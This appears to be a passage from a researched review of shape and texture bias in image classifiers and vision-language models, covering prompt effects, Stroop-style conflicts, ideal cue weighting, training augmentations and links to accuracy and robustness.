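Most of the models name the shape more often than the texture, unlike the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, but they still name the texture far more often than people do. InstructBLIP has the highest shape bias of the five because it rarely names the texture, although InternVL-Chat names the shape more often than it does. GPT-4V's match scores are low partly because it refused to answer for about a tenth of the images. All these models date from early 2024 or before, so their scores are poor evidence about current systems.

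### What the language model changes

The preference for shape could come from the language model or the image encoder. To find out which, Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 of the models with their encoders alone, which classified images in the way described for CLIP.

Adding the language model changed the shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points. Only four of the 11 changes were statistically significant, two in each direction, and the average change was close to zero. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, for example, has almost the same three scores as its encoder, the CLIP with a vision transformer in the table. Most of the gap between these models and an ordinary ResNet-50 therefore comes from the encoder. Training an encoder on images and text is not enough to produce this gap, because the CLIP built on a ResNet-50 has a shape bias of only 21%.

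Gavrikov and colleagues put more emphasis on the differences between models and their encoders, noting that the error consistency between the two never exceeded 0.79. That is compatible with an average change of zero, since a language model can alter many individual answers without favouring either cue. LLaVA-NeXT 7B and its encoder had an error consistency of 0.675. Each named the shape in about half of the images, so their results matched on about 84% of them. The language model changed the outcome for the remaining 16% or so, almost equally often in each direction.

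Gavrikov and colleagues also looked at how the models divided their probability among the 16 letters. In the three models where they could measure this, nearly all of it went to one letter. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the letters for the shape and the texture were the two most probable in only 17.7% of images. The researchers conclude that the encoder passes on information about both cues and the language model effectively discards one.

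The probabilities are weak evidence for the second half of this conclusion, because a model can assign almost all of the probability to one letter and still represent the other cue internally. Training a linear classifier on the language model's later layers would show whether it does.

### Naming a cue in the prompt

Gavrikov and colleagues next replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same sentence with "texture" in place of "shape". The shape prompt usually had little effect, while the texture prompt had a larger one. They also automated the search for better prompts by having a second language model write a prompt, receive the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and use them to write another.

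The search had its largest reported effect on InternVL-Chat 1.1, whose shape bias ranged from 49% with one prompt to 72% with another. With the neutral question it was 68%, so prompting lowered the score by 19 points but raised it by only four. The researchers ran the search on the same images they used to report the results. Picking the best of many prompts this way tends to exaggerate the effect of prompting, which matters more for the four-point rise than for the 19-point fall.

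The image encoder in these vision-language models processes the picture without the prompt, so its output is the same whichever cue the prompt names. If changing only the prompt changes the model's answer from "cat" to "elephant", the encoder's output must have contained enough information for both answers.

Telling people to name the texture also lowers their shape bias, but it mostly makes them miss both cues. When Geirhos and colleagues gave people this instruction, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%. People named the right texture in only 14.2% of the images, which means that they named the shape in about 33% and neither cue in more than half. Gavrikov and colleagues found that prompts generally left models' accuracy about the same. If that holds for InternVL-Chat's most texture-biased prompt, texture answers replaced shape answers, and the model named the texture in about 45%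 of images, up from 28%. This difference between people and the model fits the evidence that style transfer left the textures harder for people to recognise than for networks.

Prompts had less effect on images that combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. InternVL-Chat followed the coarse structure in 34.5% of the answers that matched either photograph, and the prompt search shifted this figure only between 32.9% and 38.6%. Altering the image has a much larger effect. Adding noise to the 2019 images raised LLaVA-NeXT's shape bias to 89.5%, and shuffling patches lowered it to 8.4%, but such alterations work by destroying one of the cues.

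### Matching shapes through words

In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) tested whether GPT, Gemini and other models could match shapes. Each picture had four panels, and the model had to say which of three shapes was identical to the one in the first panel. The researchers changed the shapes' orientation, texture, colour or background. When they changed both orientation and texture, every model's accuracy on flat shapes fell below 80% (guessing would give 33%), while people scored nearly 100%. Texture isn't one of the possible answers, so the test measures sensitivity to shape when the surface varies.

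The models did better with outlines of familiar objects than with irregular shapes that have no name. When asked to explain their answers, they usually described a shape as "bulky" or "narrow", or compared it to a bird or a house. Eppel and colleagues therefore suspected that the models were comparing something close to verbal descriptions. To test this, they had one model describe each shape separately and gave only the descriptions to a second model, which had to find the match. The second model did about as well as a model that had the picture, or slightly worse.

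So words can carry enough information to account for the models' accuracy, but that doesn't prove that the models rely on something like words when they have the picture. That explanation would be much more convincing if a model with the picture failed on the same shapes as a model with only descriptions, as measured by error consistency.

### Printed words and ink colours

A vision-language model can also read text inside an image, which creates another kind of conflict. In the Stroop test, an experiment from 1935, people had to name the ink colour of words such as RED printed in blue. They took 110 seconds to name 100 ink colours when the words conflicted and 63 seconds when the colours appeared as plain squares, as Xie and Alanwar recount in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). The ink colours did not affect how fast people read the words.

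Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, adapted this test for eight models. They printed ten colour words in each of ten ink colours, making 100 images. In 90 of these, the word and the ink conflicted. Two of the models, CLIP and the similar SigLIP-2, choose the caption that best fits an image. The researchers gave them ten captions about the word ("The text says red") and, separately, ten about the ink ("The text is written in red color").

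On the conflict images, CLIP chose the correct word caption 97.8% of the time and the correct ink caption 20% of the time. SigLIP-2 scored 100% and 5.6%. Guessing would give 10%, so SigLIP-2 did worse than chance on ink, as one would expect if the printed word drew it towards the wrong caption.

Teker and colleagues then made the word harder to read by reducing its contrast with the background. The table shows what CLIP's answers matched.

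| Contrast | Word | Ink |
|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 12% |
| Medium | 83% | 17% |
| Low | 68% | 32% |
| Letters invisible | 0% | 100% |

CLIP can identify the ink colour when there is no legible word. It chose the right colour in 78% of images when the researchers replaced the colour words with scrambled letters.

Another control suggests that the word's meaning has little to do with the result. When the researchers printed the made-up word "zarp" in every ink colour and added it to the list of possible colours, CLIP chose it every time. CLIP seems to match the letters in the image with the same letters in the caption, and in the main test the caption with the wrong ink colour always contained the printed word. Testing captions that describe the ink without naming a colour, such as "the text is the colour of a banana", would show how much of the effect depends on this overlap.

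The other six models write their own answers. When asked "What color is the word in this image?", most of them usually gave the printed word. Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour, while InstructBLIP named it for 28.9% of the conflict images and LLaVA for 54.4%. BLIP-2 mentioned both colours for 31.1%. The question is deliberately ambiguous, so "red" is not clearly a mistake when the word RED is printed in another colour.

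Clearer questions helped the sixth model, Qwen2-VL, but not consistently. These are five of the nine prompts in one comparison:

| Wording | Ink named correctly |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image." | 88% |
| "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" | 58% |
| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45% |
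| "Ink color only" | 24% |

In an earlier comparison, Qwen2-VL scored only 31% when the prompt told it to ignore the written word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may draw attention to it. That explanation doesn't fit the last row well, because the shortest prompt did worst and doesn't mention the word. Whatever the reason, a score of 97% shows that Qwen2-VL has the information about the ink, so testing only one prompt would have been misleading about what it can do.

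### Are words encoded more strongly than colours?

Teker and colleagues looked for the cause inside CLIP. They averaged its activity over all images with the same word, and separately over all images with the same ink colour. They then tried to turn RED into BLUE by subtracting the RED average from an image's activity and adding the BLUE average. They counted the edit as successful if the image then fitted the new caption better than the old one.

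Word edits succeeded for every pair of words, but ink edits succeeded for only 36.7% of colour pairs. On average, the changes for words were about twice as large as those for ink. The averages for different inks were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.79, so swapping them changed little. The researchers conclude that CLIP encodes words more strongly and more distinctly than ink colours, which would explain why the word usually determines CLIP's answer when the two conflict.

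The edits are good evidence for this explanation in CLIP, because changing the word's part of the activity changes which caption fits. A related comparison is less convincing. Adding a word to a coloured image changed CLIP's activity more than adding colour to a grey word did. But the coloured images were solid blocks of colour, so adding the word also shrank the coloured area from the whole picture to a few letters. Adding colour to the grey word left the layout as it was.

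The explanation may not apply to the models that write their answers, because the researchers did not examine those models' internal activity. CLIP also does not always favour the word. In a small set of more realistic images, it favoured the word on a red EXIT sign but the colour of a green STOP sign.

### Small disagreements and ideal weights

A forced choice shows which cue an observer followed, but not how much the other cue influenced them. Two observers may both call every cat with elephant skin a cat, although one ignores the skin and the other almost says "elephant". Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has an older method that can distinguish them. The observer estimates a quantity, such as a length or a position, from two cues that indicate slightly different values. If the estimate lies a fifth of the way from the first cue's value to the second's,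 the observer gave the second cue a weight of 0.2.

Researchers can compare this weight with an ideal one. Suppose an image and a sentence both indicate where a marker is on a line, and each is right on average but has some random error. Call the estimates $x_v$ (from the image) and $x_t$ (from the text), with variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$. If the errors are unrelated, an average that gives the image a weight of $w$ has the variance

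$$w^2\sigma_v^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_t^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_t^2} = \frac{1/\sigma_v^2}{1/\sigma_v^2 + 1/\sigma_t^2}$$

Each cue's weight is therefore proportional to one over its variance. For example, let the typical error (the standard deviation) be 0.10 for the image and 0.05 for the text. The variances are 0.01 and 0.0025, and one over the variance is 100 and 400. The image should get a weight of 100/500 = 0.2. If the image puts the marker at 0.60 and the text at 0.50, the best estimate is

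$$0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.52$$

The combined estimate has a typical error of $\sqrt{1/500} \approx 0.045$, lower than for either cue alone. If blurring doubles the image's error to 0.20, the image's ideal weight drops to 25/425, or about 0.06, and the best estimate moves to 0.506.

People nearly follow this rule in some tasks. Ernst and Banks reported in 2002 that people combine sight and touch in a nearly ideal way, relying more on touch when visual noise makes sight less reliable.

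The method also addresses a problem with the 2019 images, which is that nobody knows how recognisable each cue was to each observer. Researchers first measure an observer's errors with each cue alone. Giving little weight to a cue the observer recognises poorly is sensible and does not count as a bias, but if the observer recognises the cue well, something other than poor perception must explain the low weight.

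The image of a cat with elephant skin cannot be used to measure how much weight an observer gives to shape and to texture, because there are no answers between "cat" and "elephant". To measure those weights, researchers would need a quantity that both cues indicate, such as how far a surface tilts away from the viewer. The disagreement also has to be small. When two cues disagree strongly, they may not come from the same source, and an ideal observer would sometimes be right to ignore one.

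### Six models and a ruler

Xie and Alanwar used the method to compare how vision-language models weigh an image and a sentence. The image showed a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1, with six levels of blur and noise. The sentence gave the marker's position at six levels of precision, either exactly or as a range such as "between 0.44 and 0.56". Each of the 36 combinations had 250 trials, and the two cues differed by up to 0.10. The researchers calculated each model's weight on the image from how much its answers changed when the marker moved and the sentence stayed the same.

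They then plotted these weights against the ideal ones. A slope of 1 means that a model adjusts its weights as much as it should when the cues become more or less reliable, and a slope of 0 means that it doesn't adjust them at all. The table gives slopes for two versions of the ideal observer. One treats the sentence as an estimate with bell-shaped errors, as in the formula above. The other takes the sentence literally, with every position within the range equally likely and positions outside it impossible.

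| Model | Slope, bell-shaped errors | Slope, literal range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but none adjusted fully by the stricter standard. Two of them look almost ideal in the first column, so the verdict depends heavily on how an ideal observer should interpret the sentence. The literal version seems fairer, since the sentence states a range. (On 39% of the conflict trials, however, the marker in the image lay outside that range, so a model that took the sentence literally had reason to doubt one of the cues.)

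A slope also doesn't show whether the weights are too low overall. The models' average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, compared with ideal averages of 0.15 to 0.54. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler from the image, five of the models almost stopped using the image, giving it an average weight of at most 0.07.

The more serious complication is that between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. A model with a weight of 0.2 on the image might blend the cues on every trial, or it might copy the sentence on 80% of trials and read the image on the other 20%. Both give the same average answer, but switching is less accurate. With the errors from the worked example, its typical error is 0.063, compared with 0.045 for blending, and it does worse than always using the text. The models seem to switch a lot. They may choose the better cue more often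 when it is more reliable, but that isn't the same as combining the two, as people do with sight and touch. A plot of the individual answers would distinguish blending from switching, because blending produces one cluster between the two values and switching produces a cluster at each.

The prompt's wording matters here too. The original prompt told the models to combine the two sources. When the researchers removed that instruction, the slope rose for four of the five models they retested. For example, InternVL3.5-8B's slope rose from 0.35 to 0.52.

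Xie and Alanwar also describe an earlier study by Ma and colleagues, who gave nine models an image and a text version of the same stimulus and blurred only the image. Many but not all of the models relied less on the image as it became blurrier, in a way consistent with the ideal rule. Xie and Alanwar's test is stronger because they also varied the reliability of the sentence. A model that stops using blurry images would pass the earlier test even if it ignored how precise the text was.

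### Purple bananas

A prompt that doesn't contradict an image can still compete with it, because a word such as "banana" suggests a colour. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, for instance making a banana purple, and drew a box around each one. They asked the same six models either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?"

On clear images, the models reported the colour shown 64% to 79% of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by only 0.04 to 0.09. Naming objects without a typical colour, such as cups and umbrellas, either left the probability unchanged or raised it slightly, so the drop probably comes from what the models have learned about objects with a typical colour, such as bananas and stop signs.

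The researchers also reduced the colour in the photographs in steps. In five of the six models, the object's name had a larger relative effect when there was less colour. It reduced the probability of the correct answer by 6% to 12% on clear images and by 10% to 36% at the fourth of the weaker colour levels. An ideal observer would also rely more on expectations as the evidence got weaker, but Xie and Alanwar could not establish whether the models gave expectations the right weight. Their prediction of the ideal answers failed a check on objects with no typical colour, where expectations should not have mattered.

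## What sets a network's preference and what changes with it

Most of a vision-language model's preference for shape or texture comes from its image encoder. The encoder's preference could come from its architecture, the photographs it is trained on, the objective that defines what counts as a good answer, or the data augmentation that training usually includes, which means altering the photographs at random as the network learns. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the preference to the photographs in 2019, and Kayyam attributed it to the architecture in 2026. Researchers can test such claims by changing one of these factors and keeping the others fixed.

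### Teaching networks to name the shape

If the architecture of CNNs made shape hard to learn, a CNN should struggle to classify images by shape even when trained to do so. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on the 2019 conflict images. They trained one copy of each network to label the images by shape and another to label them by texture, so the correct answer for a cat with elephant skin was "cat" for the first copy and "elephant" for the second. They used about 700 of the images for training and the rest for testing. Every test image used an object or texture photograph that was absent from the training images.

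Both networks learned the shape labels at least as easily as the texture labels. But the comparison favours shape, because each shape category has ten source photographs and each texture category has three, which left nine and two for training after one per category was held back. Style transfer also seems to damage textures more than shapes. The experiment with Navon letters, which avoids both problems, gave a similar result.

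So CNNs can learn to answer by shape when the labels require it. Ordinary training must contain something that leads them to texture instead.

### Cropping

Random cropping may be one reason networks prefer texture. Standard ImageNet training rarely uses a whole photograph. It crops a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the area and enlarges it to the usual size. A small crop of an elephant may contain plenty of skin but only part of the outline, which makes shape a less reliable guide to the label.

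Hermann and colleagues trained four CNNs with random crops and again with a fixed crop from the centre.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

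Centre crops raised the shape bias of all four networks, but each still named the texture more often than the shape. Accuracy fell, probably because random crops give a network more varied examples to learn from. Random cropping therefore explains some, but not most, of the preference for texture.

### Colour, blur and noise

Hermann and colleagues also altered the appearance of half the training images, chosen at random. Distorting the colours, blurring the image and adding noise each raised ResNet-50's shape bias, and noise had the largest effect (from 19.5% to 30.7%). Rotating the image by a quarter or half turn made no difference.

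They then added the changes one after another. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet categories.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
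| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

This improvement is more convincing than the one from rotation training, which came mostly from the network naming textures less often. Here the shape match more than tripled. The architecture and photographs stayed the same, so the alterations (and the longer training in the last row) must account for the change.

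Colour distortion and blur together raised the shape bias on the conflict images by 11 points without lowering ImageNet accuracy, and they also produced most of the improvement on sketches. The remaining changes doubled the shape bias again, but they raised sketch accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by nearly six.

### The training objective

ImageNet's labels, which include many breeds of dog, could encourage networks to rely on texture. If so, a network trained without labels might prefer shape. SimCLR is one method of training without labels. It shows a network two altered versions of the same photograph and trains it to represent them similarly.

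A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. But SimCLR also distorts the colours of the training images and blurs them. When Hermann and colleagues trained a network on labels with the same alterations, its shape bias was 40.4%, slightly higher than SimCLR's. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 76.3%, compared with 75.8% for the network trained on labels without them, so a network can have a higher shape bias without losing accuracy.

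Other objectives without labels gave scores from 14.4% to 32.3%, so removing the labels does not reliably favour shape. To get an answer from these networks, however, the researchers had to train new final layers on ImageNet's labels. Those layers could have learned to use texture even if the earlier layers had no such preference. (Settings that seem purely technical matter too. Networks trained with larger updates to their weights had a higher shape bias.)

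### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2019 by training networks on images whose texture no longer indicated the category. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the original label. An elephant might have the brushwork of a seascape, for example.

The researchers made the training images with a method called AdaIN, because running a separate search for each picture, as they had for the conflict images, would have taken far too long. AdaIN passes the photograph and the painting through a trained CNN and rescales each of the photograph's feature maps to match the average and spread of the painting's. A second network then turns the result back into a picture. Using a different technique also made the training images less like the test images.

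BagNets, which can use only small patches, show how much harder the new task is. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33×33 patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17×17 patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9×9 patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are nearly enough to classify ordinary ImageNet images but not stylised ones. A network that does well on the stylised images must combine information over larger areas, though it need not use the whole outline.

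Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the conflict images from 22% to 81%. The network also answered by shape more often than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the filled silhouettes, so the effect extended beyond images made by style transfer. Since the architecture had not changed, Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture comes from the training data.

They also report that the network trained on stylised images reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs without further training, and took this as evidence that shape features carry over well. But they started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, so some of the 82.6% could be left over from that earlier training. The earlier training cannot explain all of it, because the BagNet with 9×9 patches was also pretrained on ImageNet, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 70.0%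 to 10.9% after training on stylised images. Training a ResNet-50 from random weights on stylised images alone would show how much carries over.

### A training schedule based on infancy

Four-year-olds already identify objects by shape, even though they haven't grown up among pictures whose textures change at random. Lu and colleagues suspected that babies' poor eyesight is part of the reason. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade a network's training images, heavily at first and less as training went on. They call this a developmental visual diet.

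The diet has three parts. For sharpness, it blurs an image that is $w$ pixels wide by

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \times (20/600) \times w}{100\,x}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the blur in pixels and $x$ is the observer's visual acuity. An infant with 20/600 vision has to be 20 feet from something that an adult with normal sight can make out from 600 feet. For a 224-pixel image, this infant gets a blur of about 9 pixels, whereas an adult with $x = 1$ gets 0.3.

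The diet reduces colour by mixing each image with a grey copy. If colour sensitivity is 30% of an adult's, the network's input is 30% colour image and 70% grey copy.

Contrast takes more steps. A calculation called the Fourier transform splits the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and gives the strength (power) of each. The diet then deletes every pattern weaker than a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\ 1)}$$

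Here $t$ is the simulated age in months, $P_{max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The researchers set $\beta$ and $\lambda$ themselves. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and $C_t = 0$, the threshold removes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. As $C_t$ approaches 1, the threshold drops to zero and the full image returns.

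Lu and colleagues tried different settings for the diet on a small dataset and kept three versions. They then trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The ordinary network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the diet, in which the network's simulated age increased by four months with each pass through the data, raised the shape bias to 70% and the accuracy to 65.0%. An intermediate version raised the shape bias to 83%, but its accuracy was about four points lower than the ordinary network's. The strongest version, at one month per pass, raised the shape bias to 90%.

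The method also worked with ImageNet photographs and raised the shape bias of eight other architectures, including vision transformers. The researchers judged 48 combinations of settings partly by their shape bias, which could have inflated the scores. The strongest version's score fell from 94% on the small dataset to 90% on ecoset, so any inflation looks small.

### Why contrast matters most

To compare the three parts of the diet, Lu and colleagues trained networks on every combination of them.

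| What develops during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 34% |
| Sharpness | 41% |
| Sharpness and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Earlier researchers had focused on blur, so the dominance of contrast was unexpected. Each row describes a single network, but a gap of about 30 points is probably too large to come from differences in random starting weights.

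It is less clear that the important factor is contrast rather than loss of detail, because deleting weak patterns also removes fine detail. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) estimate in *The Shape of Events* that the power in ImageNet photographs is inversely proportional to frequency raised to the power 2.46, so a pattern 42 times finer than the coarsest has about a ten-thousandth of its power. A 224-pixel image can hold patterns up to 112 times finer, so a threshold of one ten-thousandth would remove much of the finer half. Unlike an ordinary blur, this filter keeps fine patterns that are strong, such as those produced by a sharp outline, which may be why it favours shape so effectively.

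The researchers also had more freedom to adjust the contrast step than the blur. They chose the contrast step's two free settings partly for their effect on shape bias, whereas human measurements fixed the strength of the blur at each age. A stronger blur might have narrowed the gap.

### Does the order matter?

Lu and colleagues also trained a network on the same degraded images in a random order, mixing clear and infant-like images throughout. After the first 20 simulated months, its shape bias was markedly lower than that of the network trained in the human order, so the degraded images explain only part of the result.

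This is surprising, because a network that meets clear photographs at the end of training has every opportunity to go back to texture. That seems to be what happened with stylised training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on stylised and ordinary photographs together, its shape bias was 34.7%. After further training on ordinary photographs alone, it fell to 20.5%, about the same as a network that had never seen a stylised image. (Both figures come from the 2020 paper on error consistency.)

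The two results may differ because Lu's group improved the images gradually, whereas Geirhos's group switched all at once. But Lu's group also used much smaller weight updates, which would make early preferences harder to change. Training both networks with updates of the same size would distinguish between these explanations.

*Learning More by Seeing Less* (Li, Liu and Lee, 2025) found that training order also matters with line drawings. A small CNN trained on drawings and then on colour photographs recognised 73.6% of the photographs, compared with 68.8% for a network trained only on photographs. When the order was reversed, accuracy on photographs fell to 13.4%, because the network lost most of what it had learned from them. Starting with simplified images can help, but only if training ends with the kind of image the network has to recognise.

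### Is 90% the highest shape bias on record?

Lu and colleagues claim that their networks show "the strongest reported reliance on shape information to date". They compared these networks with CNNs, vision transformers, networks trained without labels and vision-language models. However, the 2023 paper *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* had already reported higher scores for another kind of model.

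*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) used models that create pictures from written descriptions to classify images. To classify an image with a diffusion model, one adds noise to it and has the model remove the noise, once with the description "cat", once with "elephant", and so on. The description that leads to the most accurate reconstruction becomes the answer. The paper reports shape biases of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, which generates images by a different method, compared with an average of 96% for people.

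All three generative models beat the previous record holder, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters (adjustable weights). *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) had presented that transformer as the closest match to human shape preference. Lu's networks may well beat it too, but the claim to a record is wrong as stated, because 90% is below all three generative models and even the 94% from the small dataset is below Imagen's 99%.

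The scores are not quite comparable either. Lu and colleagues take the median of the 16 category scores, which ignores how badly a network does in its worst categories. Their ordinary ResNet-50 has a median of 32% to 34% but averages about 43% in another of their analyses. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the diet brings a ResNet-50 close to the human score with roughly a thousandth of the big transformer's parameters.

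Size alone doesn't guarantee a high shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter CLIP-style encoder was more accurate than a 5-billion-parameter relative but had a significantly lower shape bias. The generative models were also smaller than the 22-billion-parameter transformer and were trained on less data. Their high scores may come partly from noise, which hides fine detail and is present throughout the training of diffusion models. That would fit Hermann and colleagues' finding that noise was the most effective single alteration, but it would not explain Parti's score of 92%.

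### Architecture or data?

Different training methods have given ResNet-50 shape biases from about 20% to 90%. Changes to the architecture with ordinary ImageNet training have had smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues tested CORnet-S and two other networks from the same brain-inspired family. Two of the three had shape biases of 15% and 20%, and the one with the most extensive recurrent connections reached 37%. They also replaced all the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that transformers use to exchange information between positions. Its shape bias was 20%, compared with 23% for an ordinary network trained in the same way.

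The second experiment is a limited test of transformers because each position could exchange information only with a neighbourhood of 7×7 positions, unlike in a vision transformer.

CLIP provides the best evidence that architecture matters. OpenAI trained its CLIP models on the same data, yet the shape bias is 21% with a ResNet-50 and 60% with a vision transformer. Gavrikov and colleagues found that CLIP models with ResNets generally scored well below those with transformers. The models differ in size as well as design, but the pattern suggests that a transformer gains more shape preference from this kind of training than a CNN does. If so, the effects of architecture and data depend on each other, so there is no single answer to which matters more.

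Architecture can also limit what a network can learn. A BagNet with 9×9 patches couldn't use an object's outline, however much it was trained on stylised images. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) instead uses architecture to increase shape bias, by changing how a CNN pools its responses. Max pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, and dilation spreads out the positions it compares. Changes like this may be useful for encouraging networks to rely on shape, but they don't establish why ordinary CNNs prefer texture.

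Kayyam used striped squares and dotted circles that favoured neither cue, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of architecture. But even his network without local filters did better with texture, so the result doesn't suggest that the design of CNNs causes the preference. The evidence that training can reverse the preference within one design is much stronger, since several groups have done it by different methods.

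Geirhos and colleagues also tested a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, and found a similar preference for texture, so the preference is not particular to ImageNet. Augmentation also matters, because it changed the preference when the collection stayed the same. Ordinary photographs seem to let a CNN succeed by using texture, and standard cropping seems to encourage this further.

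### Does a higher shape bias make networks more accurate?

The title of the 2019 paper continues "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". If that were true, raising shape bias would have practical value even for people with no interest in human vision. The table combines the paper's results with shape biases the same group published in 2020.

Object detection is the task of finding and naming objects in a scene, and a higher score is better. Corruption error covers 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. It is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and a lower score is better.

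| ResNet-50 trained on | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 21% | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 35% | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary photographs | 21% | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network with by far the highest shape bias was the least accurate, and it did no better than the ordinary network at object detection or on corrupted images. The most accurate network, which Geirhos and colleagues named Shape-ResNet, had no more shape bias than an ordinary one. It beat the ordinary network by only 0.6 points on ImageNet, and some or all of that may be due to its much longer training. Training on stylised images together with ordinary ones seems to help, but the improvement doesn't increase with shape bias.

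Kim and colleagues found that Shape-ResNet was better than an ordinary ResNet-50 at recognising shapes on their own, so its shape bias understates what it learned. Sensitivity to shape may therefore still contribute to accuracy, even if preference for shape does not. In Kim and colleagues' wider comparison of ResNet-50s, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet made more use of both shape and texture. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that, among 16 successful ImageNet architectures, the more accurate ones named the shape more often but did not name the texture any less.

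These are correlations, and their direction changes with the method, so no general rule connects shape bias and accuracy. Across architectures, a higher shape bias went with higher accuracy. Within ResNet-50, Hermann and colleagues' strongest alterations raised the shape bias and lowered accuracy, while the mildest version of Lu's diet raised both.

### Does it make them more robust?

The network trained only on stylised images makes many more mistakes than the ordinary network on undamaged photographs, but matches it on corrupted ones, which suggests that corruption adds fewer errors to its total. Results for individual types of corruption are mixed, and the table gives four of the 15 errors.

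| ResNet-50 trained on | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Brightness | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 79.8 | 74.7 | 56.6 | 76.8 |
| Stylised images only | 71.2 | 88.8 | 79.0 | 89.3 |
| Both together | 66.2 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 69.7 |

The network trained only on stylised images did worse on blurred images. Blur removes fine texture but leaves the overall form, so a network that recognised whole objects by their shape should cope with it well. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. This explanation fits other evidence that stylised training teaches local contours more than global shape.

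*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested the 2019 explanation by raising shape bias in another way. Besides stylised images, the researchers trained networks on edge maps drawn by another network from the training photographs. The edge maps raised shape bias but did not consistently improve robustness to corruption. Only style transfer improved it considerably.

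Edge maps did not improve robustness, as they should have if preferring shape made networks robust. The paper proposes that stylisation works as ordinary augmentation. It teaches the network to tolerate changes in surface by showing it each object with a strange surface, and the higher shape bias is largely a by-product. This also explains why Shape-ResNet kept some of its robustness after its shape bias returned to normal.

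Later work mostly supports this view. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) tested it on a set of ResNet-50 networks, so that differences in architecture could not affect the comparison. Summarising earlier research, Burgert and colleagues report that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

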